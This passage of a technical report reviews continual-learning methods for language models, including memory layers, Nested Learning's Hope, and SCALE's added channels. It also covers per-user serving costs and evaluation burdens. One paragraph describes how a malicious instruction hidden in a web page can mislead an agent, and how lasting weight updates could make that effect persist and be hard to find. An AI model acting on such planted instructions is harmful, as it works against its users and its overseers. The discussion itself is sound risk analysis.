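To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore process many users' tokens in one batch, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. Batching doesn't work for weights that differ between users.

Qwen3-8B shows the size of the problem. Suppose each user had a personal version of the output grids in a quarter of its feed-forward layers. That is 9 grids of 4,096 by 12,288 numbers, or about 0.9 GB per user. To give 64 users one token each, the chip would have to read this much:

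| What differs between users | Weights to read |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 GB |
| A rank-16 LoRA addition | 22 GB |
| Output grids in a quarter of the layers | 73 GB |
| All the weights | about 1,000 GB |

Personal weights look better when the alternative is a long context. In this model, one user's stored keys and values for 100,000 tokens take about 15 GB. If 0.9 GB of fast weights could replace that context, serving would become cheaper. The needle results show that fast weights can't yet replace all of it.

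Updating can also require extra storage. The essay on the continual learning overhang points out that Titans must store its running record of surprise, which is as large as the memory itself. Even a memory that resets makes earlier computation harder to reuse. With ordinary attention, a provider can save the keys and values of a shared opening, such as a company's standing instructions, and reuse whatever part matches a new request. A delta-rule memory blends everything into one state, so it can resume only from points where the software saved a copy. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM, a widely used serving program, saves Kimi K3's state every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt.

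The work of checking updated models may be harder to reduce than the work of serving them. A developer tests a model before release, and the results apply only to those weights. Cursor can run its regression checks on each new version because there is only one every few hours. If a million users each had a model that changed every night, testing each model on even 1,000 questions would mean generating and grading a billion answers before morning. The provider couldn't safely skip these tests, because even a few updates can damage a model's general ability, as updating on twenty facts did in O'Neill and colleagues' work.

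Much technical alignment research also assumes frozen weights, according to the overhang essay. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page can mislead an agent today, but its effect normally ends with the session unless the agent saves the instruction in its notes. If reading changed the weights permanently, the effect could outlast the session. An owner can delete a bad line from a notes file, but its effect on the weights would be hard to find. The provider could restore an earlier copy of the weights, but that would also erase everything useful the model had learned since.

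According to the essay, companies will probably be among the first customers for lasting weight updates. A provider could train one copy of a model on a firm's code and documents, check it, and serve it to all the staff. This would restore much of the benefit of batching and leave only one model per company to test. But one person's unusual preferences, such as an editor's, would still have to go in a notes file.

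## Does storing new knowledge in separate parts of a network prevent forgetting?

O'Neill and colleagues trained each new fact into weights that their model also used for everything else, and its general ability fell along with its memory of earlier facts. A developer could instead write a new fact into weights that the old abilities rarely use. Changing weights can't damage a skill that doesn't depend on them. O'Neill and colleagues did try a penalty called O-LoRA, but it only kept new facts apart from each other, not from what the model already knew. Researchers at Meta, Google and Samsung SDS have built stronger kinds of separation into language models.

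### A memory with a million slots

Lin and colleagues at Meta use a memory layer, a large table that takes the place of a feed-forward layer. In Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, the model has 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers, and layer 12 has a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value. For each token, the layer does the following:

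1. It computes a query from the token's internal representation.
2. It finds the 32 slots whose keys best match the query.
3. It adds up those slots' values, giving more weight to the better matches.
4. It strengthens or weakens the result depending on the token, then passes it on.

Four heads do this in parallel, so a token reads at most 128 slots. The calculation resembles attention, but the keys and values are trained weights, so they remain after the text leaves the context. The layer builds each key from two halves. Two lists of about a thousand half-keys each combine into a million keys, so a query needs only about 2,000 comparisons instead of a million.

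Even so, a batch of training text reads thousands of slots, and many of them probably hold general knowledge, such as grammar. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot a batch had read, the model still forgot a lot. They therefore borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the words that set one document apart from others:

score = (reads of this slot ÷ all reads in the batch) × log[(B + 1) ÷ (b + 1)],

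where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text and b is how many of them read the slot. They used 1,000 such batches. Suppose one slot gets 1% of the new batch's reads but also appears in 999 of the ordinary batches. Its score is 0.01 × ln(1001/1000), or about 0.00001. Another slot gets only 0.2% of the reads but appears in nine ordinary batches, so it scores 0.002 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.009. The second score is about 900 times higher. Training then changes the values of the 500 top-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

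The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, filling each batch with rewordings of a single fact. The model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% after LoRA and 89% after full fine-tuning. Neither of those methods taught the model more of the new facts. Storing a fact also took very few slots. For example, changing 25 slots was enough for the model to answer how long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin was banned for.

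The comparison left out replay, the most obvious alternative, in which a model trains on old data along with the new. Lin and colleagues object that a model would have to rehearse more and more as it gained experience. This could matter over years of use, but the comparison covered only 1,000 facts, and in Bethune and colleagues' experiments a small amount of old text greatly reduced forgetting.

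They also trained their own method with a simpler optimiser than the other two methods. It still forgot less when all three used the same optimiser, so the optimiser doesn't fully explain the difference. The general questions were also hard for a model of this size. The ordinary model seems to have scored about 0.14 out of 1 at the start, so an 89% drop left it below 0.02.

### Does the result hold up elsewhere?

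A group at the University of Michigan has tested the method twice on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three of the model's feed-forward layers with memory layers and retrained those layers on general conversations. The model then learned trivia quickly and lost less of its maths ability than with full fine-tuning, the only method they used for comparison.

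The second test included LoRA. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, trained the model on 60,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They checked for forgetting with trivia questions and with perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better:

| | Medical questions | Trivia | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
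| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory beside the old layers | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| The same, with trainable strength | 37.8% | 22.3% | 13.1 |
| Memory instead of the old layers | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The low forgetting carried over to a different model, but the model learned less. With memory layers added beside its existing layers, it gained 2.5 points on the medical questions, about half as much as with LoRA. These figures use the Michigan group's own rule for choosing slots. With Lin and colleagues' rule, the same design gained only 0.2 points. When training could also adjust how strongly the memory affected the rest of the network, the model learned more but forgot more trivia.

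Gupta and colleagues report only one learning rate for each method, so their figures don't show how much LoRA would have forgotten at a lower rate if it too had gained only 2.5 points. Piskorz and colleagues' results suggest that a lower rate could make a large difference.

None of these models has more than 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models tend to forget less anyway, so the advantage of memory layers might shrink with size. But a larger table would give new facts more room. Nobody has published experiments that show which effect is larger.

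### Blocks that update at different speeds

Google's approach separates knowledge by how often it changes. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, fill the space between a transformer's fast attention and its frozen feed-forward layers with a chain of feed-forward blocks. Each block has its own chunk size C. During a chunk its weights stay fixed, and at the end of the chunk they change all at once:

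new weights = old weights − Σ (learning rate × gradient), summed over the C tokens in the chunk.

Suppose three blocks update once every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. If Monday's correction about the test database arrives at token 400, the first block takes it in at token 1,000, but later updates may overwrite it within the hour. The third block takes it in only at token 100,000, as one line in a chunk of 100,000 tokens. The third block should therefore retain information that comes up repeatedly better than a rule that someone states once.

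Behrouz and colleagues argue that the chain resists forgetting because knowledge that one block loses may survive in another that updates less often. Ordinary training also links the blocks' starting weights, which could let the block that lost the knowledge recover it.

Their full design, Hope, combines these blocks with a version of Titans that also learns to change its own update rule. For the main tests of forgetting, they used two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They kept ordinary attention, converted the feed-forward layers, and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens.

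In the first set of tests, the model had to sort texts into categories that were introduced in sequence. The categories were 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, 77 kinds of question to a bank and 70 Wikipedia topics. Hope was more accurate than both elastic weight consolidation and a method that gives the model an external learner. It also beat the same Llama models with the same extra training but ordinary layers, which had to rely on their context. This last comparison rules out the extra training as the explanation.

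In another test, the models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang into English from material in their context. Learning the languages one after the other made the ordinary model's translations much worse, almost as poor as they were with pretraining alone. Hope improved with each added memory level, and with three extra levels it nearly matched the ordinary model's scores from learning each language separately.

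These baselines leave out the strongest alternatives, including replay and on-policy training. A model with a notes file could also reread the Manchu material. The tests show how well Hope handles a long stream of input, but not whether it retains what it learned after weeks of unrelated work.

Hope's results at larger sizes are encouraging, but they come mostly from tests of language and common sense, which don't measure forgetting. The full design beat a transformer on these tests by 2.2 points with 760 million parameters and by 4.7 points with 1.3 billion, though the larger models also trained on more than three times as much text. Without attention, Hope remained weak at exact recall. In a search for one of several similar items hidden in 16,000 tokens, it scored 14.8% and the transformer scored 61.4%. The version of Hope with attention scored 60.8% on this test, so the blocks didn't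 improve on attention.

No one appears to have independently reproduced the continual-learning results. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI systems at IBM, said they don't solve forgetting, though updating at several speeds might reduce interference. He also worried that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users, making it harder to trust. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that almost all of Hope's parameters can change during a session, so separate copies for each user would cost even more than with Titans.

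Behrouz and colleagues write that their model, Hope, hasn't solved forgetting in general. They think some forgetting is unavoidable because a network of limited size has to discard something to make room for new knowledge.

### Adding room before an update

Google's follow-up on sleep starts from this limit. In that paper, Behrouz and colleagues say Hope can only postpone forgetting, since it moves knowledge between blocks without adding capacity. The sleep method therefore gives the next, slower block a small set of new weights before a fast block updates:

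1. It calculates the fast block's update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It trains the new weights so that the model will behave the same after the update as it did before. All the other weights stay frozen.
3. It applies the update and clears any weights that earlier rounds of sleep had added to the fast block, so that the fast block has room again.

This version classified texts more accurately than plain Hope when categories arrived in sequence. The paper has the same lead author as *Nested Learning*, so it isn't an independent check. The comparison again leaves out replay.

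Behrouz and colleagues also found that storing knowledge in new weights wasn't enough to make it useful. After the transfer, the new weights contained the knowledge, but the model hadn't learned to use it and imitated its earlier version poorly. They had to add reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for continuing a text as the earlier version would have done.

### New channels beside a frozen model

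Samsung SDS's method freezes all of the original weights. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *SCALE*, make every layer wider, so that new signals travel through the network beside the old ones. Each grid of weights W gains three new parts:

old channels = W × old signals + W₁₂ × new signals

new channels = W₂₁ × old signals + W₂₂ × new signals

W₁₂, the weight from the new channels to the old ones, determines whether the new channels can affect the old ones. Suppose the old channel's own weight, W, is 3, the old signal is 2 and the new signal is 5. If W₁₂ is 0, the old channel outputs 3 × 2 = 6, as before. If training changes W₁₂ to 0.1, it outputs 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5, and every later layer receives a slightly different input.

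SCALE-Preserve keeps W₁₂ at zero in every layer. SCALE-Adapt trains it in all but the three lowest layers. For each token, SCALE-Route uses the adapted output when it clearly differs from the preserved one, and the preserved output otherwise.

Lee and colleagues took a Llama model with a billion parameters and trained it on Korean web text, 60 billion tokens in all. These are its average scores on five English tests and three Korean ones:

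| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.1 | 51.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.8 | 57.2 |
| LoRA | 42.6 | 57.3 |
| SCALE-Preserve | 46.1 | 53.1 |
| SCALE-Adapt | 46.2 | 55.1 |
| SCALE-Route | 46.5 | 55.5 |

SCALE-Preserve lost only about one point in English, but gained two points in Korean, compared with six for full fine-tuning. SCALE-Route did better on both, keeping nearly all of the English and about 70% of the Korean gain. SCALE-Preserve still forgot a little because its new channels add to the score of each possible next word, which can change an answer even though the old signals never changed.

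The Korean results are weaker than the averages suggest. Most of the gain came from one two-choice test, where full fine-tuning raised the score from 53% to 65%. On a yes-or-no test, every method scored between 50% and 53%, hardly better than guessing.

In a second experiment, a model with 160 million parameters learned to answer questions about 50,000 invented people, then about 20,000 new ones. Full fine-tuning cut its accuracy on the first group to about 15% within 200 steps. With SCALE-Route, that accuracy stayed at 100% for 4,000 steps, then gradually fell to 36.9% as the model learned the new answers. This is much better than the alternatives tested, but it is still severe forgetting.

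Lee and colleagues chose learning rates at which most of the methods learned about the same amount of Korean, as measured by perplexity, which makes the comparison fairer than Gupta and colleagues' test. They left English text out of the training because rehearsal would have made the methods harder to compare. That makes sense for studying how the design works, but a developer who wanted a bilingual model would mix in some English, and ordinary fine-tuning might then lose much less of the model's English.

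The new channels also make the network larger, which limits how often they can be added. For the Korean training, SCALE gave a 16-layer model about as many new trainable weights as four extra layers would contain. Four such rounds would roughly double the size of the network's layers. A company could accept that growth to add a new language, but not to make corrections every week.

### Is a bigger network a new architecture?

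In the July 2026 version of their paper, Lee and colleagues argue that progress now depends less on adding parameters than on scaling the right structure. Their experiments can't show this, because none of them compared SCALE with a larger ordinary model.

In *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning*, Hahn and Raghavan (2026) argue mathematically for changing a network's structure. For any task, some range of weight settings works well enough. A network doing two tasks needs a setting that lies in both ranges, and the overlap shrinks as the tasks become more different. If the data keep changing, training the weights alone eventually stops working. Hahn and Raghavan therefore use a search program to change the number of units in the network, then transfer what the old network had learned to the new one. In some of their tests, this reduced the error by a factor of up to 100.

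Hahn and Raghavan mainly tested an increase in size. Under this report's definition, adding more of the same units is closer to scaling than to a new architecture, although their conclusion sounds like support for the latter. A proponent of scaling could accept their argument and reply that a large model starts with spare capacity, as Marek and colleagues' results suggest. The argument does count against expecting a model of any fixed size to keep learning forever. Their experiments used much simpler networks than language models, so they don't show how soon a large transformer would run out of capacity.

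### What separation costs

Shared weights cause forgetting, but they also let a network generalise. If new knowledge has its own weights, the rest of the network may not be able to use it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the strictest form of SCALE, which they say "inherently lacks learning capacity".

In SCALE-Preserve, new channels receive signals from the old ones, so new knowledge can build on old knowledge, but the old channels receive nothing from the new ones. If Monday's rule about databases were stored in the new channels, the existing layers used to write test scripts couldn't use it to plan the script. The rule could affect the script only through the new channels' own contribution to the choice of each word.

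Memory layers are less isolated, because the model can read any slot while processing any text, but the text still has to lead it to the right one. Lin and colleagues found that the model reads partly different slots for different wordings of a fact, and training helps it answer a question only if it reads at least one slot that training changed. The question "Which database do the tests use?" might lead the model to the rule, while a request to fix the login page might not. They tested how well their model answered questions about the facts it was taught, not whether it could combine them or act on them. Dai and colleagues' models showed that good recall doesn't guarantee that a model can use what it has learned.

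Separation may only need to be temporary. In the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus keeps a new memory apart only until the neocortex has absorbed it. The sleep method imitates the separation more closely than the absorption, because it keeps adding separate weights instead of working the new knowledge into the old ones. Training on varied examples, which improved both retention and use of new knowledge in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, doesn't require separate weights.

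The tests so far support separation mainly for isolated facts, such as the name of a test database, which don't need to change how a model does anything else. Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval from an external store is the natural way to handle such facts today. They want to use memory layers for skills such as coding, where it is harder to know what to retrieve. But skills probably depend more on shared weights than isolated facts do. Neither Lin's group nor the Michigan group tested whether a model with memory layers gets better at a job with practice.
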